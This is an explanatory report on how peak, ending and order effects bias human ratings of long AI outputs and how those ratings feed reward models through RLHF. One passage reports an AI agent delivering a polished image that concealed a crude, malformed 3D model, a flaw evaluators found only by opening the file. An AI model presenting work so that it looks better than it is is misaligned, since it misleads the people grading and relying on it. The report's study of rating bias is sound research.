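# Peak, ending and order effects in how human raters judge long AI outputs

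## How people rate long AI outputs, and what the ratings train

Peak, ending and order effects occur when people's overall judgment of something long depends disproportionately on its most intense moment, its last part or its opening. Psychologists described such effects decades before language models existed. They matter for AI because developers ask people to judge AI outputs, then use those judgments to compare and train models. These outputs have grown from a paragraph to research reports, extended conversations and folders of finished work, but the judgment is often still one number or one choice.

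A rater is a person who judges AI outputs, for pay or on request (many papers write "annotator"). A holistic rating is one overall score or choice for a whole output. A segment is any part of an output, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a step in an agent's work or a turn in a conversation. This report is about how a rater's impressions of the segments combine into the holistic rating. Psychologists have made specific proposals, including the peak-end rule, under which people's summary of an experience depends on its most intense moment and its end. Few experiments have tested these proposals on raters of long AI responses, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as essay grading and web search.

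### What raters see and do

In the simplest format, the rater reads a request and one output, then picks a number on a scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical scale that runs from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). Long reports tend to get wider scales and several scores. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, three PhD-level raters read six reports on the same question and gave each one separate whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The mean of the three became the reference score. The expert ratings in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) run from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Each of these scores still covers the whole report, so it is up to the rater how much each page counts.

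In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. The screen in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) shows the question above two panels, one for each answer, and the rater scrolls within a panel if the answer doesn't fit. Raters can't see all of two long answers at once, so they compare them partly from memory. Some projects also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Clinicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) marked their preference on a five-point scale, and the researchers discarded any rating that took less than ten seconds.

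Instructions can also prescribe how raters compare answers. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) had raters extract the key points from a reference answer, check two candidate answers for each point, and choose the one that covered more or declare a tie. This took about seven minutes per pair, for answers of a few hundred words. The procedure leaves less room for a general impression than simply asking which answer is better.

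Raters can judge a conversation turn by turn or as a whole. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several methods using chatbots of that period. In one, a crowdworker and a bot took six turns each; the worker marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end scored the bot from 1 to 5 on each quality. In another, the worker chose between two candidate replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. In a third, the worker read two complete conversations side by side and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Rating the whole conversation can catch repetition and contradictions that may not show in any single reply. In *InterMT* (2025), raters score each round, then score and rank whole conversations.

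According to Lambert, developers collecting preferences on conversations normally do so only at the final prompt, where the rater compares two candidate replies to the same earlier conversation. The last reply decides the judgment because nothing else differs. A recency effect, in which raters give extra weight to what comes last, can arise only when they are supposed to judge the whole conversation.

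### An example: grading a day's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and engineering work. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when an expert was grading a particular task for the first time. Even with this much time spent, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

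Few raters get an hour to judge a long output. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work, and the median pairwise comparison took 1.92 minutes, although the instructions allowed up to 20. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read about 480 words in that time. In more than half of the pairs, the two documents differed in length by more than that. The lawyers saw the same three documents across three pairs, so the later comparisons needed less new reading, but the times still suggest a good deal of skimming.

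Raters also need more time to judge an output fairly when its flaws are well hidden. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes comparing an AI deliverable with a human one, and at most 30 minutes when the comparison involved two AI deliverables. Most finished sooner because the AI work often had glaring errors, but grading was expected to take longer as the work improved. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported an example of a well-hidden flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, and evaluators had to open the 3D file to see that the model it was supposed to depict was crude and malformed.

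### From a judgment to a trained model

Ratings like those in *GDPval* measure model performance, and developers use the same rating formats to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of its outputs, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to score outputs. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

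A comparison is recorded as the request, the two outputs and a label for the preferred one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million such records for questions that call for long answers. They come from public votes between chatbots, earlier research ratings, and Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counted as preferred if it had the higher score despite appearing later. Lambert notes that even when raters have said how strongly they prefer an output, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training. Scores on a scale can also be turned into pairs by matching the highest-scoring output with a lower-scoring one. These labels don't show whether a rater preferred an output for its closing paragraph or for its quality throughout.

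The reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that produces a single number for a whole output. To connect that number with the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It takes the difference between two outputs' scores and turns it into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

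Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

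Training works backward from raters' choices to scores. The reward model starts with poor scores, and each comparison produces a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores are about 1 apart, whatever the raters' reasons were. The formula also assumes that all outputs can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for other methods.

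In the last stage, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its original version. No one reads the new outputs during training, so the reward model's predictions of what raters would like replace actual ratings, and those predictions include any skew learned from the raters' earlier labels.

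Some current training doesn't depend on human raters. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. AI judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people) also now supply many preferences. The mix of human and automated feedback behind the newest models is not public, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

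### Three kinds of order

When a rater compares two research reports as the ninth item of an afternoon, "order" can mean several things, and papers that mention "order effects" do not always specify which.

One kind of order effect comes from the order of segments within an output. Raters show a primacy effect when they give extra weight to the opening, and a recency effect when they give extra weight to the conclusion.

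Raters comparing two reports may also prefer one because of where it appears on the screen (left or right) or in the sequence (first or second). This is called position bias. It resembles a primacy effect, since many people will read the left-hand report first, but it applies to whole outputs and would exist even if the rater weighed every paragraph equally.

The order of items in a session can also affect ratings. A ninth item may look good because the first eight were very poor, or the rater may be tired by then. The influence of earlier items on the current rating is called a carry-over effect. Smith and colleagues identify it as a problem for scores on a scale, because the first model a rater sees can affect how that rater uses the numbers afterwards.

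Researchers normally deal with placement and session order by randomising them. *Too Good to Be Real?* shuffles which answer goes on the left. The evaluators in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) saw reports one at a time in random order, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* got their tasks in random order. Randomising spreads the distortion evenly over the models, so across many ratings it adds noise without favouring any model, but it doesn't make any single judgment fairer.

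Randomising the order in which raters see outputs does not control for the order of segments within each output. A report's conclusion comes last wherever the report appears on the screen, so if raters overweight conclusions, averaging over many randomised comparisons will not remove the bias. To detect it, an experimenter has to edit the outputs, for instance by moving the same error from the final paragraph to the middle. Ordinary rating projects have no reason to do this, and a statement that a study "randomised the order" is no evidence against primacy or recency effects within the outputs.

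### When unequal weighting is a bias

Some segments of an output deserve more weight than others. A long mathematical solution with a wrong final answer has failed, even if most of its lines are sound. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how serious GPT-5's failures were when its work had lost to a human professional's. About 3% of those failures were catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis. If a medical report has nineteen good paragraphs and a wrong diagnosis in the twentieth, a rater is right to let that one paragraph decide the score. The ending of a support conversation can also deserve extra weight, because that is where the customer's problem is or isn't solved.

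Bias here therefore means a weighting that the rater, or the task's owner (whoever wants the ratings and will use them), would reject on reflection. Unequal weighting alone is not enough, because a rater who failed a report for a wrong diagnosis would stand by the decision. But suppose a rater marks a report down heavily for a clumsy last sentence. If shown that the same sentence on page three would have barely mattered, the rater would probably want to revise the score, so the weighting is a bias.

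In *JudgmentBench*, the better legal documents were nearly always longer. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one. The better document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The drop suggests a bias towards length, but the researchers decline to call it one because thorough legal analysis takes space and the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. Whether the lawyers would reject their own choices depends on what the extra text added, which can't be determined from the win rates.

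Position is easier to test than length because an experimenter can move a segment without changing its wording. If raters penalize the same harmless slip more at the end of a report than in the middle, its location is responsible, and few owners would defend the difference. The test works only if moving the segment doesn't change its consequences. A wrong figure in the first step of an agent's work can corrupt every later step, so a rater who penalizes it more than the same figure in a closing remark, where it corrupts nothing, is weighing the damage.

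## The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. The rule is usually discussed with duration neglect, the finding that an experience's length has little effect on its summary rating. Psychologists developed both ideas in the early 1990s from experiments on pain, discomfort and short films. All the experiments in this section come from general psychology, and none of the participants rated AI outputs. But most participants did something similar to holistic rating, since they went through an experience moment by moment and then gave one number for the whole.

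### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless film clips. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, including footage of amputations. Each clip had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Each student saw half of the clips in the long version and half in the short version. While watching, students moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

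The pleasant clips lasted 37 seconds on average in the short version and 111 seconds in the long one. Tripling the length raised the average overall rating only from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clip of a puppy playing with a flower scored slightly lower when it was longer (30.4 against 33.5). By the end of the long version, students' feelings about the puppy had dropped from mildly positive to neutral. Across all the clips, length had a small effect, and changes in moment-to-moment feelings explained all of that effect. In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the clips after seeing the whole set, and length mattered even less when they ranked from memory.

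Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992) that is closer to a rater's job, because participants judged a record of someone else's experience. They saw discomfort scores from 0 to 10, supposedly reported every five minutes by a person enduring something like loud drilling, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. An equal combination of the worst score and the last score accounted for 94% of the variation in these judgments, and adding the episode's length accounted for only another 3%. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five minutes of discomfort.

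Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose more pain over less. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. When asked which trial they would like to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

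The preference depended on feeling some relief at the end. For 21 students, reported discomfort fell by at least two points on a 15-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and 6 of them chose the short trial. The researchers worried that reporting discomfort continuously might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without the continuous reports, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

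On average, the students correctly judged the difference in length between the trials, but this judgment had almost no relation to their choices (a correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people had the information and didn't use it. If the same is true of raters, a rater could know that the middle of a report was weak and still give it little weight in the score.

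Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients undergoing a colonoscopy, who reported their pain every 60 seconds and then rated the whole procedure both immediately and a month later. The ratings followed the pain at the worst and final moments. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but length had no significant effect on the ratings. The physician and nurse also rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's reports, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

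*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a later trial in which Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one that ended with a short extra period, during which the tip of the instrument stayed still in the rectum. Patients who had the longer procedure felt less pain in its final moments and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant. They also returned for repeat colonoscopies at a higher rate.

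### Snapshots and averages

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain these results by comparing two ways that memory might work. If memory resembled a film, people could replay an experience and add up its moments, and a longer unpleasant experience would always seem worse. If memory resembled a handful of snapshots, people would average the ones they had kept. Length would drop out, because a snapshot doesn't show how long anything lasted. The researchers favour a version in which most moments get no weight at all and a few selected ones determine the summary. With equal weights on the two moments in the rule's name, this gives:

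peak-end score = (peak + end) / 2

Fredrickson later proposed that people remember the peak and the end because these moments carry the most personal meaning. Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) summarise the idea in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*: the peak shows how enjoyable or threatening an experience can get, and the end shows that a person can get through it.

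In a 1991 study, Fredrickson found that the last part of an experience may need to feel like an ending to shape how people judge the whole. People had three half-hour conversations with a new acquaintance. Among those who believed they would not continue on another day, views of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt in the last conversation. This match disappeared among people who expected to continue. The last conversation was just as recent for both groups, so a recency effect would have appeared in both. The distinction could matter for AI outputs, because a report has an obvious conclusion, whereas the latest reply in a chat may not be the last.

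The founding experiments are strong evidence against adding up, but they are weaker evidence for the peak-end rule over a plain average of all moments. The two discomfort series from Varey and Kahneman's experiment show the problem (higher numbers are worse):

| Series | Total | Plain average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6.0 |

The longer series is worse in total, slightly better on average, and much better by its peak-end score. Participants judged it much better, which fits the peak-end rule, but someone who averaged the whole series would also have preferred it. The colonoscopy trial is ambiguous in the same way, because the mild extra minutes improved the ending and presumably also lowered the average pain. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the option with the better peak-end score has the worse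 average.

### Two responses that change places

Suppose a rater reads two AI responses of ten segments each and privately scores every segment from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The rater gives every segment of response A a 6. The segments of response B get 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 9, 4, 4, 5 and 8. B opens and closes well and has one excellent passage in the middle, but the rest is mediocre.

A's mean is 6.0 and B's is 56 / 10 = 5.6, so A is better on average. A's peak-end score is also 6.0, because every segment scores 6. B's peak is 9 and its last segment is 8, so its peak-end score is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5. A rater who follows the peak-end rule would prefer B by a wide margin, although seven of its ten segments are worse than A's.

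The ranking can reverse even if the rater takes the whole response into account. Let w be the share of the rater's judgment that comes from the peak-end score, with the rest coming from the mean. B's overall score is then 8.5w + 5.6(1 − w) = 5.6 + 2.9w, while A's is 6.0 for any w. B wins when w is above about 0.14, so a rater can give the mean up to about 86% of the weight and still prefer B.

In the pain experiments the peak was the worst moment, and a text can have a bad peak too. Suppose B's fifth segment cites a court case that doesn't exist, and the rater gives it 0 instead of 4. If 5 is neutral, that segment is now the most extreme, because it is five points from neutral and the excellent passage is only four. B's peak-end score becomes (0 + 8) / 2 = 4, and A wins easily. But if the rater mainly remembers the excellent passage, B still gets 8.5. The mean barely changes, from 5.6 to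 5.2. When an output has both a brilliant passage and a terrible one, the rule gives no clear prediction unless we specify which counts as the peak.

### The plain average predicts ratings just as well

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 earlier results. The peak-end score correlated with people's overall ratings at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, and it held across the conditions the researchers compared. The length of an experience had essentially no effect on ratings. The peak and end also predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did.

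However, the plain average predicted ratings about as well as the peak-end score. This makes the correlation of 0.581 hard to interpret, because the peak, the end and the average tend to rise and fall together. They do so partly because the average includes the peak and the end, and partly because some experiences are worse overall than others. A patient having a bad colonoscopy will probably report more pain at the worst moment, at the end and on average than a patient having an easy one. Even if patients based their overall ratings on the average of every minute, those ratings would still correlate strongly with the peak and the end.

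Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier research on music by Rozin, Rozin and Goldberg, in which listeners' memory of a piece's emotional intensity correlated 0.82 with its peak, 0.81 with the peak and end together, and 0.80 with the average. These correlations are too close to show which of the three the listeners used.

AI outputs probably have the same pattern, since a model that writes one good paragraph is likely to write others. For most pairs of outputs, a rater would then prefer the same one whether they followed the mean or the peak-end score. Which score they follow matters for pairs like A and B, where a few segments differ sharply from the rest.

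A fairer test is whether the peak and the end predict anything that the average doesn't. Schäfer and colleagues ran this test with 54 students, who listened to 11 songs chosen to be unfamiliar and reported the intensity of their emotions throughout. The average influenced their overall ratings most, but peaks and endings contributed substantially beyond the average. The researchers concluded that people average all the moments and may give some of them extra weight. This is a much weaker claim than the original snapshot theory, in which most moments have no effect, but the example of A and B shows that a little extra weight can change a choice.

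Tully and Meyvis (2016) challenged the second half of the rule in *Questioning the End Effect*, arguing that people do not inherently over-weight endings when they evaluate experiences. Their objection matters for research on raters because a correlation between the quality of a report's conclusion and its overall score would not establish an end effect. Good reports tend to have good conclusions, so researchers would have to show that the conclusion's quality still predicts the score after controlling for the quality of the rest of the report.

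### Days, gifts and everyday happiness

The rule predicts ratings less well when an experience consists of many separate episodes. *Evaluating Multiepisode Events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009) used data from three national samples of people who had reconstructed a day episode by episode. According to the review of earlier research in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the average of the episodes, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated the day. People largely ignored how the day had ended, and peaks contributed mainly when they made comparative judgments. Rating a long agent session may be more like rating a day than rating a minute in cold water, because the session also contains many episodes. But many raters of AI outputs make comparative judgments, so peaks may still affect their ratings.

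Very simple experiences may not follow the rule either. Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) reported that trick-or-treating children were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to reproduce this result in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the largest experiment, people rated a Mars bar at 5.72 out of 7 and a lollipop at 4.53. They rated a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76, about the same as the Mars bar alone, whereas the peak-end rule predicts a drop to about 5.1.

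Mah and Bernstein found no significant drop in the other two experiments either, although the third, which used toys, was too small to provide strong evidence. Together, the data were about eight times as likely if there was no peak-end effect as if there was one. The original candy experiment was also small, with only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people can judge short, simple events accurately without relying on a few moments. A plain average would also have predicted a drop to about 5.1, so the absence of a significant drop counts against averaging as well.

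*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on everyday well-being. Across four samples, 1,889 people reported how happy they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, then answered questions about their happiness overall. The researchers checked whether people's happiest and most recent reports predicted these answers after accounting for the average of all their reports. They ran 18 tests, using single moments, whole days and whole weeks as the peak or the end. Ten showed a significant effect, which is mixed support for the rule.

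The effects also depended on the question. When people rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", their happiest moment and their last report both had a small influence beyond the average. Adding them raised the share of variation explained from 46% to 48%. When the researchers asked people to estimate their average response over the four weeks, neither the happiest moment nor the last report had a detectable influence. The best week still did, so this wording didn't remove every distortion. It is also unclear how much of the effect on the general question was bias, since that question covered more than the four weeks.

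### What might carry over to reading

A rater reading a long AI response differs from a patient in pain in several ways, some of which may strengthen the peak-end effect while others weaken it.

Reading usually stirs only mild emotion. Li and colleagues note that the classic experiments involved intense feelings, and that the average tends to predict ratings as well or better in calmer, everyday experiences. By that standard, the peak-end rule is unlikely to fit ratings of a competent market report. But the rater's own feelings may not need to be strong. Varey and Kahneman's participants looked at numbers describing a stranger's discomfort, and the colonoscopy staff watched someone else's pain, yet both groups' judgments closely followed the worst and last moments. It may matter more whether one moment stands out from the rest, as an invented court case does in an otherwise ordinary legal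 memo.

Raters can also scroll back to check a passage they are unsure about, whereas the snapshot explanation is about memory. This resembles the gift experiments, where people still had both sweets when they rated them. However, rereading helps only if raters do it. The students in the cold-water experiment could remember which trial was longer but did not use this in their decision. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* generally worked too quickly to reread much.

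Raters normally judge an output as soon as they finish it, and the evidence suggests that this neither prevents nor guarantees a peak-end effect. Fredrickson and Kahneman's students rated each film clip immediately, and their ratings still followed the peak and the end. Li and colleagues report that the influence of peaks and endings is strongest soon after an experience and fades over weeks, as people rely more on general knowledge about the event. Mah and Bernstein's participants also gave their ratings immediately but showed no peak-end effect.

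Duration neglect looks less likely to carry over. People give length more weight when something draws their attention to it, as Li and colleagues point out, and the length of a document is hard to miss. Length also means something different in a text, because three more pages might be padding or might contain the analysis the reader needed, whereas thirty more seconds of cold water only add discomfort. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* didn't behave as if length were irrelevant.

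Raters are supposed to judge how good an output is, while participants in most of these experiments rated how something felt. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, cite a proposal by Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely that judgments about feelings depend more on the end and on how the experience changed, while judgments meant to inform depend more on the beginning. If this holds for text, a rater checking a report for accuracy might give extra weight to the introduction, which would be a primacy effect.

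### The nearest cases: mental arithmetic and a word-learning app

In the experiments most similar to rating a long text, people did mental work and then rated it as a whole. Hsu and colleagues had 401 participants add numbers that appeared one at a time on a screen, in five to nine blocks of about a minute each. One block in the middle was harder than the others and one was easier, so the hardest block never came first or last. After each block, participants rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7. A few minutes after finishing, they rated the total effort and discomfort of the task.

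The peak and end ratings together explained 73% of the variation in remembered discomfort, with the peak counting for more than the end. The number of blocks made no difference, even though the researchers asked about the total amount. These results are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear, because the average rating of the blocks correlated with remembered discomfort slightly more strongly (0.86) than the peak (0.84) or the end (0.76) did. Once the researchers accounted for the average, the peak and end explained only another 2.4% of the variation. The results for effort were similar, with the peak and end explaining another 3%.

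This small addition doesn't prove that people were averaging, because when the researchers entered the peak and end first, the average explained only another 3.8%. The two accounts overlap so much in this task that neither explains much beyond the other. So for ordinary outputs of fairly even quality, a rater's holistic score might be close to the average of the segments even if the rater relied partly on a few moments.

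*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a phone app for learning English words. In the first experiment, 32 Chinese students learned either four or eight words, then rated the task's pleasantness from 1 to 9. The eight-word version took nearly twice as long (115 seconds against 61), but its average rating was not significantly different (6.7 against 7.0). Overall ratings correlated 0.761 with the mean of the peak and end ratings, but only 0.314 with the average rating across all pages.

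The gap is much wider than in the larger experiments, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. After using the pages, students watched a recording, rated each page, and then immediately gave their overall rating, so one set of answers could have influenced the other. The eight-word version required more work as well as more time, so the similar ratings aren't a clean test of duration neglect.

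Xie and Li's second experiment is more informative because they changed individual pages. They gave 56 students the same eight-word task. Some students saw brighter colours and a cartoon character on the page announcing that the task was complete, on the final check-in page, or on both. Students rated the plain version 1.60 on a scale from −4 to 4. Decorating only the completion page, which the researchers had chosen as the likely peak, raised the rating to 2.60. Decorating only the check-in page raised it to 2.69, and decorating both raised it to 2.87, so decorating a second page added little.

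A plain average of the page ratings can't easily explain increases of this size. Judging by the percentages Xie and Li report for the first experiment, the eight-word task had about 19 pages. Decoration raised the completion page's rating by about 1.3 points, which would lift the average of 19 pages by only about 0.07, but the overall rating rose by a full point. Either the students weighted that page far more heavily than the others, or the decoration improved their impression of the whole app, which would be a halo effect.

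The experiment has other limits. Only six students in the first experiment had named the completion page as their peak, and it came near the end of the task, so its position may explain some of its influence. The students also judged how pleasant a two-minute task had felt. The equivalent test for a long AI report would be to improve one page, ask raters to judge the quality of the whole report, and see whether the score rises by more than that page's share.

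## How the worst and last turns shape ratings of a conversation

A conversation is easier to study than a report because it is already divided into turns. Researchers can ask people to rate each turn and the whole conversation, then see which turns' ratings best predict the overall rating. In most such studies, later turns predicted it better than earlier ones. This could be because people remember the end best or because the end of a conversation matters more, and only experiments can separate the two explanations.

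### Six replies and a final score

The most direct evidence from raters of AI outputs comes from Smith and colleagues. For the format in which crowdworkers marked each of a bot's six replies and then gave a final score, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the final scores:

final score ≈ a + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₆t₆

Here t₁ is the rating of the first reply, t₆ that of the last, and a is a constant. Each rating is an average over the three qualities that workers judged. The weights tended to be higher for later replies. Smith and colleagues call this a possible recency bias and suggest workers may have remembered the latest turns more strongly when choosing a final score.

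This finding is tentative for two reasons. The researchers had only about 68 final scores per bot, which is not many for estimating six weights. Workers also gave the turn ratings and the final score on the same screen, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the two more similar. A worker who had just marked the last two replies as dull might give the bot a lower final score than they would have without rating each turn.

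The first replies also gave workers little to judge. Every conversation began with the worker saying "Hi!", so the bots mostly answered with greetings. On the preference question, workers approved 67% of first replies from both the strongest bot and the weakest. By the sixth reply, they approved 70% of the strongest bot's replies and 46% of the weakest bot's. The bots' final scores were 4.19 and 3.30, respectively. If workers based these scores on a general opinion of the bot, which the yes-or-no marks captured only partly, then the later marks were better evidence of that opinion. A regression that pooled the bots would then give later replies more weight even if every worker had a perfect memory.

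### Five methods with different winners

Smith and colleagues also tested which rating method best separated good chatbots from worse ones. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three alternatives: the same bot without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a model of the same size trained on Reddit without further training on dialogue. The table shows how often each method favoured the full BlenderBot on the preference question.

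| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller bot | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two conversations that bots had with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply from one bot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Give one bot a final score | 58% | 60% | 71% |

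The two turn-by-turn methods leave out the opening replies and reduce each conversation to a single result. The researchers expected the full BlenderBot to be better, so they took a higher percentage in its favor to mean that a method was more sensitive. No method was the most sensitive in every comparison. Comparing whole conversations worked best when the bots differed in reply length, perhaps because the difference is obvious side by side. This result may reflect raters' preference for longer replies more than the method's ability to detect quality. For the smaller bot, the final score did slightly better than the other methods.

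The last column is the most relevant to bad turns. The bot without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. People who chose between replies while chatting preferred BlenderBot in 93% of conversations and in 82% of individual turns. People who read complete conversations preferred it only 70% of the time. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is very obvious to someone in the conversation, but less obvious to someone who only reads it. If so, rating whole conversations made bad turns count for less. A rater following the peak-end rule would have given the worst turn extra weight only if they noticed it.

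### Conversations that users chose to end

Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, studied ratings from a much larger group of people. Their chatbot competed in the Alexa Prize, in which university teams build bots that talk to users of Amazon's voice assistant. Users could talk for as long as they liked and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. The team trained a neural network on 15,576 rated conversations to predict each rating from the words. They measured its accuracy by root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight.

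The error was 1.04 points with whole conversations, 1.24 with only the second half and 1.44 with only the first half. The second half therefore contained more information about the rating, and Larionov and colleagues took this as a sign that the last impression has more impact than the first.

They also pointed out that when a conversation breaks down and the user gives up, the breakdown has to come at the end. Suppose a bot talks sensibly about films for ten turns, then stops understanding the user, who quits and gives it 2 out of 5. The reason for the low rating is in the second half, so that half will be more useful for predicting the rating, even if the user remembers all ten good turns. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length of every conversation. The first half of a conversation with the bot was also more structured, so it probably varied less between users.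 The team doesn't say whether it trained a separate model for each half. A model trained on whole conversations might predict ratings better from one half than the other because of how it was trained.

The team's other evidence concerns goodbyes. When Amazon's software recognised that a user wanted to stop, it ended the conversation immediately. For requests the software missed, the team added a script in which the bot asked whether the user would like to stop and then said something pleasant. Conversations that ended with this script had 11% higher ratings. Larionov and colleagues attributed the difference to the positive ending because they saw no other difference between the two groups. But the user's wording determined which ending they got, and people who say "stop" may be less satisfied than people who hint that they have to go.

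Users' moods and personalities can produce differences of this size. In the same data, people who said at the start that they felt great gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than people who said they were unhappy. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people also tend to give higher ratings. A generous rater will probably approve more turns and give a higher final score, so approvals and final scores will correlate even if no turn influenced the score.

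*Viola* (2021), a paper by another Alexa chatbot team, looked for a link between users' tone of voice and their ratings. The team expected one because they thought users would be most affected by what happened just before they rated. They found no correlation between ratings and automatic scores for satisfaction, emotional intensity or positivity. This is only weak evidence against a recency effect, since the software may have been poor at detecting how users felt.

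### When the last turn deserves more weight

People often start a conversation to get something done, and the last turn may show whether they succeeded. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Both speakers were human, but the 32 raters judged the recommender as if it were an AI system. Five raters read each conversation, rated three of the recommender's replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page. They could not go back and change their earlier ratings.

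A successful recommendation in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than the turns before it. The raters' comments help explain why. About 11% mentioned success at the end, and one rater wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". The person looking for a film now has one, so the earlier bad suggestions wasted only a little of their time. Most people who wanted these ratings would probably approve of giving the last turn more weight, so it isn't a bias in the sense used here.

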